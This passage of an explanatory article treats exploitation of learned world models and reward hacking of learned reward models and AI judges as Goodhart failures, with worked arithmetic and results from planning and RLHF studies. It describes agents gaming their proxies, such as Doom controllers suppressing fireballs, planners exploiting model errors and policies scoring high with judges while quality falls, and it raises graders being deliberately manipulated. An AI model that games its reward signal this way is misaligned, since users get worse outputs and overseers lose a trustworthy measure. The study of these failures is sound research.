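# Exploiting Learned World Models and Learned Reward Models: One Goodhart Failure, and Which Remedies Carry Over

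## What does it mean to exploit a learned model, and why is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Many AI systems choose their behaviour using a model learned from data. In robotics and games, the model usually predicts what will happen next, while in chatbot training it usually predicts how good an answer is. The model is an approximation, so a procedure that searches hard for whatever the model rates best tends to find options the model overrates. Planning researchers call this model exploitation. Researchers who train language models call a closely related failure reward overoptimization or, more loosely, reward hacking.

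*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates model exploitation with a maze. It shows two imagined routes from the same start to the same goal. One goes around the walls and takes seven steps. The other takes three, because the agent's learned model wrongly predicts that stepping into a wall takes it through to the other side. An agent that prefers short routes picks the three-step one, and in the real maze it walks into the wall.

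*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the language-model counterpart. Zhou trained a language model on grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The model graded its own answers without an answer key, and its verdicts served as the training signal. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The training found answers that the grader accepted, just as the search found the shortest route that the maze model allowed, so neither system malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

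### States, policies and proxies

Both cases can be described in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions to earn reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the cell where the maze agent stands. An action is something the agent can do there, and a reward is a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

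A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, with the prompt serving as the state and the answer as the action. A planner instead searches each time it must choose an action. It tries many action sequences inside a world model, scores the predicted outcomes, and carries out the best sequence, or only its first action before searching again.

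The planner's simulator is a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state given the current state and action. People often call it a world model. A planner may also use a cost model, which predicts some quantity that a safety constraint limits, such as the force a robot arm exerts on whatever it touches. (Papers on planning often use "cost" for something else, the distance between a predicted state and the goal. That can mislead a planner too: Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, show that a goal cost based on visual similarity can favour spots just across a wall from the goal, a fault that has nothing to do with the dynamics model.)

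For language models, a reward model is a learned model whose output serves as the reward. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers, and its grade also serves as the reward.

The true objective is what the designer wants to maximize, such as real return in the real maze or the real quality of an answer. The proxy is the learned estimate that the system optimizes instead. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, where nobody observes the true objective directly and developers build the proxy from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. For the maze agent, the proxy is the return that the dynamics model predicts. The agent's reward function may be exactly right, since the designer does want short routes, in which case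 the error is entirely in the model's predictions of where each step leads.

### Selection on error

A candidate's proxy score is its true value plus an error. The optimizer cannot separate the two, so whether it compares action sequences or answers, it ranks candidates by the sum and favours those with the highest scores. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because its error raises its score, and the top candidates usually have some of both. So even if the errors average zero over all the candidates, they average above zero among the winners. This selection on error happens even when the optimizer has no defect, and it increases as the optimizer searches more thoroughly.

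Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, distinguish plans that score well because they are good from plans that score well only because the model's error makes them look better than they are. A longer search can accumulate more of the second kind. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, add that prediction error on sampled inputs measures how wrong the model is on those inputs, whereas a planner keeps moving towards action sequences that the error happens to favour. A dynamics model can therefore pass an ordinary accuracy test and still mislead the planner that uses it.

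In decision analysis, the same effect is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error, and with thirty such options it would average about 2.04.

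Now suppose the options differ in value. A language model writes 100 answers whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the scorer's errors are independent draws from the same distribution. The proxy scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. By symmetry, true value and error each contribute half of that on average, so the winner's true value averages only 1.77.

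| Number of answers | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The fifty-fifty split comes from the equal variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal values and errors. If both average zero, the expected true value of a candidate with proxy score x is

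x × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, a quarter of the score is real.

The shortfall in the table grows as the search widens, but the right-hand column never goes down. Picking from 10,000 answers with a noisy scorer yields a better answer, on average, than picking from 100 with the same scorer. The user gets a worse answer than the score predicted, but the extra search does no harm. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula, in which the true value would rise whenever the proxy score rises if this were the only effect. In their experiments the true value eventually fell, so there must have been another effect.

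Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that shrinks each estimate towards its prior expected value. When all scores are equally noisy, they shrink by the same factor, which removes the forecast's upward bias but leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. If the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 3.0 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 2.0, so the candidate with the lower score has the higher expected value. The correction can improve the choice only if the optimizer has information about which scores are less reliable.

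Further optimization can lower the true value only if the errors are less well behaved than independent normal noise. They might have heavier tails than the true values, so that very large errors are more common than very large true values. The top candidate then almost always has an extreme error and ordinary quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that as the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of the goal, extra selection first becomes useless and then, in the worst regime, lowers the expected true value. The errors might also grow systematically as the optimizer moves away from familiar cases, which matters more for learned models.

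### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody leans on them "for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. That wording leaves open how bad things get. On a weak reading the measure merely overstates success, as in the table above. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses the strong reading, on which optimizing the proxy past some critical point makes true performance worse. The two names for the failure differ along this line. Reward overoptimization means an actual decline in the true objective, while model exploitation covers any behaviour that the dynamics or cost model rates well and reality does not. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation and reward hacking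 formally, as cases where proxy and truth rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.)

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the measure, as in the best-of-100 example. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the options it scores highest. It applies to both planners and policies.

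Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the world changes there, and sometimes the measuring instrument fails, as when a wind gauge reads low above the speeds it was built for. With learned models, the usual cause is a fit that was adequate only near the training data. Suppose the true value of an answer depends on its length x as x − x²/10, and the training data contain only lengths between 0 and 1. The straight line x fits those data to within 0.1, so an optimizer that follows it makes answers longer and longer. The true value climbs to 2.5 at x = 5, returns to zero at x = 10 and reaches −7.5 at x = 15, where the proxy score is 15. Independent noise could not produce this decline. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an example, and they expect extremal effects to explain most of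 the fall in true score in their experiments. The maze agent's shortcut is also a case of extremal Goodhart if its training data contained many steps along corridors and hardly any into walls.

Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy relies on a correlation that breaks once somebody acts on it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, even though making an answer longer does not make it more informative. The same problem can affect dynamics models when their training data record the choices of an earlier driver or operator. A model trained on driving logs could learn that hard braking precedes collisions, because drivers brake when they see hazards that are missing from the recorded state. A planner using this model might then avoid braking even when braking would prevent a collision.

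Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that deliberately manipulates the proxy to serve its own goals. An ordinary planner doesn't qualify because it only sorts candidates by score, even though its output can look like an attack. Tian and colleagues compare bad plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has optimized until a classifier mislabels them. The comparison holds without an opponent because blind optimization is enough to produce such errors. It is less clear whether policies qualify as adversaries. Gao and colleagues set adversarial effects aside in 2022 because their models were too weak to produce them, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models could. A language model that can represent what its grader rewards has at least the means to manipulate the grade.

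### Coverage, uncertainty and distance

Extremal errors lie away from the training data, so much of the work on both failures tries to measure how far the optimizer has moved from that data. Coverage is the extent to which the proxy's training data include the states, actions or outputs that a policy would produce. Optimization tends to reduce it. As Levine and colleagues explain, a planner or a newly trained policy queries the dynamics model at the states it would visit and the actions it would take, which generally differ from those in the data. Good coverage must also extend to combinations. A plan made of individually ordinary actions may form a sequence unlike any in the dynamics model's training data, and an answer made of ordinary sentences may be just as unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

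Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. The randomness of a fair die is not epistemic, because recording more throws doesn't help predict the next one. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. Their predictions agree where the data determine the answer and differ where data are lacking, so disagreement is a sign of too little data. Levine and colleagues note that different random starting weights are generally enough to make the networks differ, even when they all train on the same data. They also warn that well-calibrated uncertainty estimates are hard to obtain from large neural networks. If the networks share a mistake, their predictions agree and the ensemble doesn't reveal the error.

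KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For language models, the comparison is normally between the policy being optimized and a reference policy, typically the model before optimization. To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the new policy than under the old. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the reference policy gave some answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 (the unit is the nat). By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, picking the best of n samples gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, developers training on human preferences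 usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

KL divergence does not measure which direction the policy has moved in. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

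## What happens when a planner optimizes against learned dynamics or learned costs?

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case of model exploitation. The agent played a scene from the game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

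The agent trained entirely inside a learned simulator of the game, built from 10,000 recorded runs with random actions, and was then tested in the real game. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, given the agent's action. Feeding its predictions back in as inputs turned this second network into a simulator. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the settings that let a small controller survive longest there. The controller is a policy rather than a planner, since the search took place during training, but the search still optimized against the learned dynamics, as a planner would.

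In some runs of the first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. In others, its movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the second network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, making such tricks easier to find.

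Their remedy was to add noise to the simulator. The second network outputs a probability distribution over what comes next, and the simulator samples from it, with a temperature setting that controls how random the sample is. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games.

| Temperature of the simulator | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
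|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was nearly perfect in the simulator but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 1.15, its simulated score was less than half as high, but its real score was the best of the five, though scores varied widely between real games (standard deviation 556). The two controllers with the highest simulated scores had the lowest real scores.

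Noise helped for two reasons. First, it allowed fireballs to appear in the simulator. The second network represents the future as a mixture of distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. At a very low temperature, the simulator never jumps to the possibility in which a fireball forms, whatever the agent does. The controller trained at 0.10 therefore needed no trick to avoid fireballs and had no reason to learn to dodge. Second, noise made tricks less reliable. A sequence of moves that extinguishes a fireball under one random draw will probably fail under the next, so a controller scores well only if its behaviour works across many simulated futures, as dodging does.

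Too much noise makes the simulator harder than the game, and the real score falls again at 1.30. The simulated scores don't show that 1.15 is the best setting, so finding it required playing real games.

### Longer search, worse plans

The Doom table gives one pair of scores per finished controller, so it doesn't show when during the search the simulated and real results diverged. Tian and colleagues measured this for planners in November 2026. They used three released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which predict the future in the feature space of an image encoder rather than in pixels. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted end state is closest to it. This distance is the "cost" in their results.

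Their main planner is the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a normal distribution. Each has 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
2. Run every sequence through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Refit the distribution's mean and spread to those 30.
5. Draw 300 new sequences from the refitted distribution and repeat, for 30 iterations in all. The final mean is the plan.

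By the end, the model has scored 9,000 sequences. This is repeated best-of-n selection, except that each iteration samples near the previous iteration's winners. If those winners ranked highly because of a model error, the next 300 candidates cluster around the same error.

Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every iteration, whereas an ordinary benchmark executes only the final plan. They always started from the same point in the simulator that serves as the real environment. For each plan, they recorded the cost the model predicted and the cost of the state the simulator reached. Plotting both costs against the number of iterations shows whether further search still lowers the cost in the simulator.

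On the Wall task, where the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 planning iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost, which the planner minimizes, kept falling throughout, while the true cost rose after iteration 11. LeWM showed a milder form of the same divergence on two tasks. Success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

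Average success understates the damage because different problems are solvable at different iterations. Tian and colleagues therefore take the problems that the plan from at least one iteration solves, and define the adversarial rate as the share of them that the final plan fails. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 122 of 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. The planner ranked the plans as designed, since the failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan in every case where the two could be compared (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube).

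The test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI, also samples action sequences but averages them with weights that depend on predicted cost.

| Task | Planner | World model | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
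| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Wall | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Reacher | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
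| PushT | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Planning stayed sound or nearly sound in six of the thirteen. The two zero rates come from about 50 problems each, so the true rates could be a few per cent. No single component explains the spread. DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method loses half its solved problems on Wall and none on PointMaze, so neither the world model nor the planner fails on every task. The result depends on whether the model has an error that the search can reach on that task.

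The error on Wall came from a fault in the training data. In the recorded images the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action shifts the position, and the failing plans exploit this error by using actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and final success rose from 39% to 82%. The same fine-tuning on the faulty labels reached only 42% success on a smaller set of problems, so the improvement came from the corrected labels and not the extra training. The most dramatic curves arguably come from an unusually bad dataset. But Reacher and Cube don't have this fault, and the planner still lost 47% of its solved problems on Reacher and 16% on Cube.

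The Wall results seem to come from errors that grow as the search moves away from familiar cases, rather than from constant noise. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a given iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at iteration 20 only 44% did. This share stayed at one half in the best-of-100 example, whereas here it shrank as the search went on, and the true cost of the plan rose. Widening the search by tripling the number of candidates per iteration brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks.

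On Wall, a developer apparently couldn't have predicted this failure from the model's accuracy, because the validation loss looked normal and novelty scores computed from the predictions barely separated failing plans from working ones. Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to planning in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom. It compares three versions of the model whose one-step prediction errors were 83%, 41% and 12% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. For nearby goals, planning success rose with accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. For more distant goals and the larger of two step budgets, the least accurate version did best, and the success rates were 80%, 14% and 26%. The comparison doesn't isolate exploitation, because small errors can also accumulate over a long prediction without any search favouring them. But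 it does show that one-step error alone isn't enough to choose a world model for long-range planning.

### How a budget lets underestimated costs through

Adding a safety constraint gives the planner a second learned model to exploit, the cost model, which predicts a harmful quantity such as the number of contacts with hazards. (From here on, "cost" means such a quantity.) The designer sets a limit on the cost, and the planner may choose only plans that it expects to stay within that limit.

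Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, filter plans with a constrained version of the cross-entropy method. In each iteration the planner samples trajectories inside the world model and adds up their predicted costs. If enough trajectories fall below the cost budget, it keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward from among them. If too few do, it keeps the trajectories with the lowest predicted cost. Either rule favours plans whose cost the model has underestimated. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, point out that the constrained method treats its cost estimates as true and makes no allowance for errors in the cost model or the dynamics.

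Suppose a planner considers 100 plans that each have a true cost of 30, against a budget of 25, so all of them should fail. The cost model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. A plan passes if its error is −5 or lower, which happens with a probability of about 16%. About 16 plans will therefore look safe even though they all exceed the budget. They won't look like borderline cases either, because their predicted costs average 22.4, which is 2.6 below the budget.

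If we add 100 safe plans, each with a true cost of 20, about 84 of them pass. A plan chosen at random from those that pass would then be safe 84% of the time. But the planner chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, and risky plans often have higher rewards, which is why the constraint is needed. If every unsafe plan in the example has a higher predicted reward than every safe one, the planner picks an unsafe plan almost every time.

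A more accurate cost model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation of the model's error is cut to 2.5, an unsafe plan passes only when the model underestimates its cost by at least two standard deviations, which happens for about 2 in 100 plans. If the planner considers 100 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is still 90%. If it considers 1,000, about 23 pass, which is more than passed when it considered 100 with the less accurate model.

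Independent noise did no harm in the best-of-100 example, however wide the search. Under a budget, the same noise can do real harm, because a wider search includes more unsafe plans and the filter has to misjudge only one that looks attractive. The example assumes independent errors for simplicity, but a cost model that misjudges a whole type of situation will accept either every plan that relies on it or none, so real failures probably come in clusters.

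In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related point about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual error rate. A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the plans that a planner selects, which are the only ones executed.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the gap into a formula. Up to a constant factor, the true cost of a policy is at most

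cost in the learned model + γβ × (average error of the learned dynamics),

where γ is the discount factor and β reflects how much the expected future cost can vary from state to state. The average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model, and the error measures how far the predicted distribution of next states lies from the real one. Meeting the budget in the model therefore guarantees nothing unless the second term is small or the planner leaves room for it. The cost function itself may be perfectly accurate. If the dynamics model predicts that a robot will stop short of a hazard when it will in fact slide into it, the planner still counts a cost of zero.

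Ma and colleagues also tested a planner without an uncertainty penalty in randomly generated 8-by-8 gridworlds. It alternated between planning in its learned model and collecting 500 new samples with the resulting policy. After 30 rounds it came close to the best policy the budget permits, but along the way it exceeded the budget more often than any version with the penalty. The violations helped improve the model, because each bad policy produced data where the model had been wrong. Violations that are tolerable in a gridworld may not be for a robot working near people.

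Real cost models can be worse than the example assumes, because their errors need not average zero. Dangerous events are rare in most training data, and Latyshev and colleagues found that this imbalance made cost predictions optimistic early in training. Their system also trains several networks to estimate future cost, and the way it combines their estimates can introduce a similar bias. With rewards, a common precaution is to take a low estimate from such a group to avoid overrating a plan, but a low cost estimate can make a plan look safer than it is. In their tests, taking the minimum led to underestimates and dangerous violations, while taking the maximum led to overestimates and worse solutions, so they settled on the average. Taking the minimum creates the same bias as the optimizer's curse. If five independent estimates have errors that average zero, the lowest is on average about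 1.16 standard deviations below the truth, even before a planner starts searching.

Tree search has the same weakness. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) uses a planner that builds a tree of possible futures and prunes every branch whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. A group of networks, trained beforehand in a detailed simulator, predicts the costs. In one task, a rover must judge the quality of rocks from a distance, and the researchers deliberately made the training simulator overstate the accuracy of the rover's sensor. When the maximum overstatement was 32.5%, the planner broke the cost limit in deployment because the cost predictions relied too heavily on the sensor readings. It behaved more safely when the maximum was 11.7%.

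In another of their tests, the planner ignored a cost prediction if the networks disagreed too much, and it kept any action without a prediction in the tree. With a strict threshold for disagreement, the planner threw out most of its predictions, pruned too little and exceeded the limit. A looser threshold kept it within the limit. Discarding uncertain cost predictions therefore makes a planner safer only if the planner treats a missing prediction as a reason for caution.

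All of these failures involve a hazard that the cost is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues separate them from cases in which the cost omits the hazard altogether. Suppose a delivery robot's cost counts collisions but not spills. If the model predicts that the robot will avoid a table and the robot hits it, the model underestimated a listed hazard. If the robot avoids the table as predicted but splashes hot coffee on someone, the predictions were right and the specification was incomplete. One can tell the two apart by executing the plan and measuring the listed cost, which is higher than predicted after the collision but matches the prediction after the spill, even though someone got hurt. More data on collisions, or a larger allowance for errors in predicting them, would not prevent the spill.

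### Planners that exploited their models little

Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for model exploitation in their own planner, *Dream-MPC*, and found little. The planner starts from five action sequences proposed by a trained policy and improves each one by gradient ascent on the predicted return. It executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the prediction horizon was short enough to limit errors and that replanning at every step helped to compensate for the rest.

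The version they tested predicts 15 steps ahead and has no penalty for uncertainty, so pessimism can't account for the result. The planner's very light search could, and this seems at least as likely as their two explanations. It takes a single gradient step on five candidates that are already sensible according to a trained policy, using 75 evaluations of the world model per decision, while two of the methods they compare it with use 120,000. The measurement also covers only one task, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their models of other environments may be less accurate. In a separate sweep over three tasks, with a different world model, they found that longer horizons or more optimization steps sometimes made performance worse, and they name model inaccuracy as a possible cause. So the small gap is good evidence that search can be safe when it is light and frequently corrected,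 but only weak evidence about heavy search.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests whether gradients are especially good at finding a learned model's weak points, as one might expect because people usually use them to construct adversarial examples against classifiers. In a simulated navigation task with hazards, it compares the predicted and actual returns of every executed plan. All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, averaging between 2.05 and 2.19 when they planned 10 steps ahead and between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30 steps. The purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic at the two longer horizons, but a version that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did.

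Most of the shared optimism can be explained without exploitation. The planners add an estimate of the value of the final predicted state, and that estimate is deliberately trained to lean towards the better outcomes in the data. An overestimate that is the same for every plan doesn't affect which plan is chosen. But a comparison among planners can't detect exploitation that all of them share, so the result shows only that gradient-based planners aren't especially prone to exploitation, not that planning in general avoids it.

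Replanning can also help a planner succeed when its individual searches go wrong. When Tian and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to plan again after observing the outcome, as the standard benchmarks do, success reached 88% on Wall, 70% on Cube and 85% on TwoRoom. The standard settings for Wall happen to stop each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to deteriorate. A planner can therefore score well on a benchmark even if its search would produce worse plans with more iterations.

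Replanning from real observations helps less when exploitation isn't the planner's main problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes when it received only the first real observation and then continued from its own predictions. Replanning from a fresh observation after every step, up to 100 times per episode, raised this only to 30%, while looking thirty steps ahead without any feedback raised it to 36%. If exploitation had been the main problem, the longer stretch of uncorrected prediction would more likely have lowered the success rate. The paper's explanation is that a five-step prediction ends too far from a distant goal to show which short plan leads towards it. A low success rate can therefore come from too short a planning horizon as well as from exploited model errors. Distinguishing the two requires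 comparing predicted and true outcomes, as the iteration curves on Wall do.

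## What happens when a policy optimizes against a learned reward model or an AI judge?

Researchers can check a robot's plan by executing it, but people usually have to judge the quality of a chatbot's answers, and collecting enough judgments to track quality through a whole training run would be too expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each small model and treated the gold model's scores as the true quality of the policy's answers.

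They optimized the proxy's score by best-of-n selection, with n as high as 60,000, and by reinforcement learning. With each method, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge among 10 answers, a description of a tornado among 100, and a pothole among 30,000. Going from the sponge to the tornado raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The pothole's gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold score varies erratically like this on single questions, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many.

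### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero at the start. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Roughly, α reflects how fast optimization improves the true reward, and β reflects how fast that improvement shrinks.

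For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

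Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers it has dropped to 0.66. Losing the rest would take 16 nats, or some 24 million answers, so the cost of sampling protects best-of-n from the worst of the curve. Reinforcement learning has no such brake, since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. (Adding a KL penalty in these experiments only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve.)

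Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near zero divergence, because its slope there is infinite. The divergence for best-of-n is calculated rather than measured, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the usual expression for it as an upper bound.

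Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than the other method to reach the same gold score, and to overoptimize by the same amount. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

With a larger reward model, the true reward peaks later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward model size, so a larger model helped by lowering β. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20.

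Training the reward model on more data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but training on 8,000 distinct comparisons was much better.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger policy gained less from the optimization because it started out better.

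The original experiment found no clean law for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak rises linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The growth is slow, because √(ln M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 as the data increase 500-fold across their range. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in ln M is almost as good (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but fits in M and √M are much worse (0.571 and 0.803).

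Their theory treats the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then cap the gain over the starting policy, and the lower one applies. A policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons can inform the policy about at most 2M answers, of which only some fraction p suits a given prompt, so the gain is also at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), roughly the value of the best of that many draws. Once K passes about ln(pM), further divergence brings no more gain, so Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

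This explains why true reward has a ceiling better than it explains why true reward declines. In the proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable, the proxy is the exact expected value of each answer given the data, which is the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Optimizing such a proxy harder can't lower the expected true reward, so the decline in real experiments must come from errors that a trained reward model makes and an ideal one wouldn't. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the rule for the KL budget still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

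### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that are language models and state which of two stories is better, whereas the proxies so far output only a number. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes as the gold model, then used it to label the training data for proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a proxy judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked.

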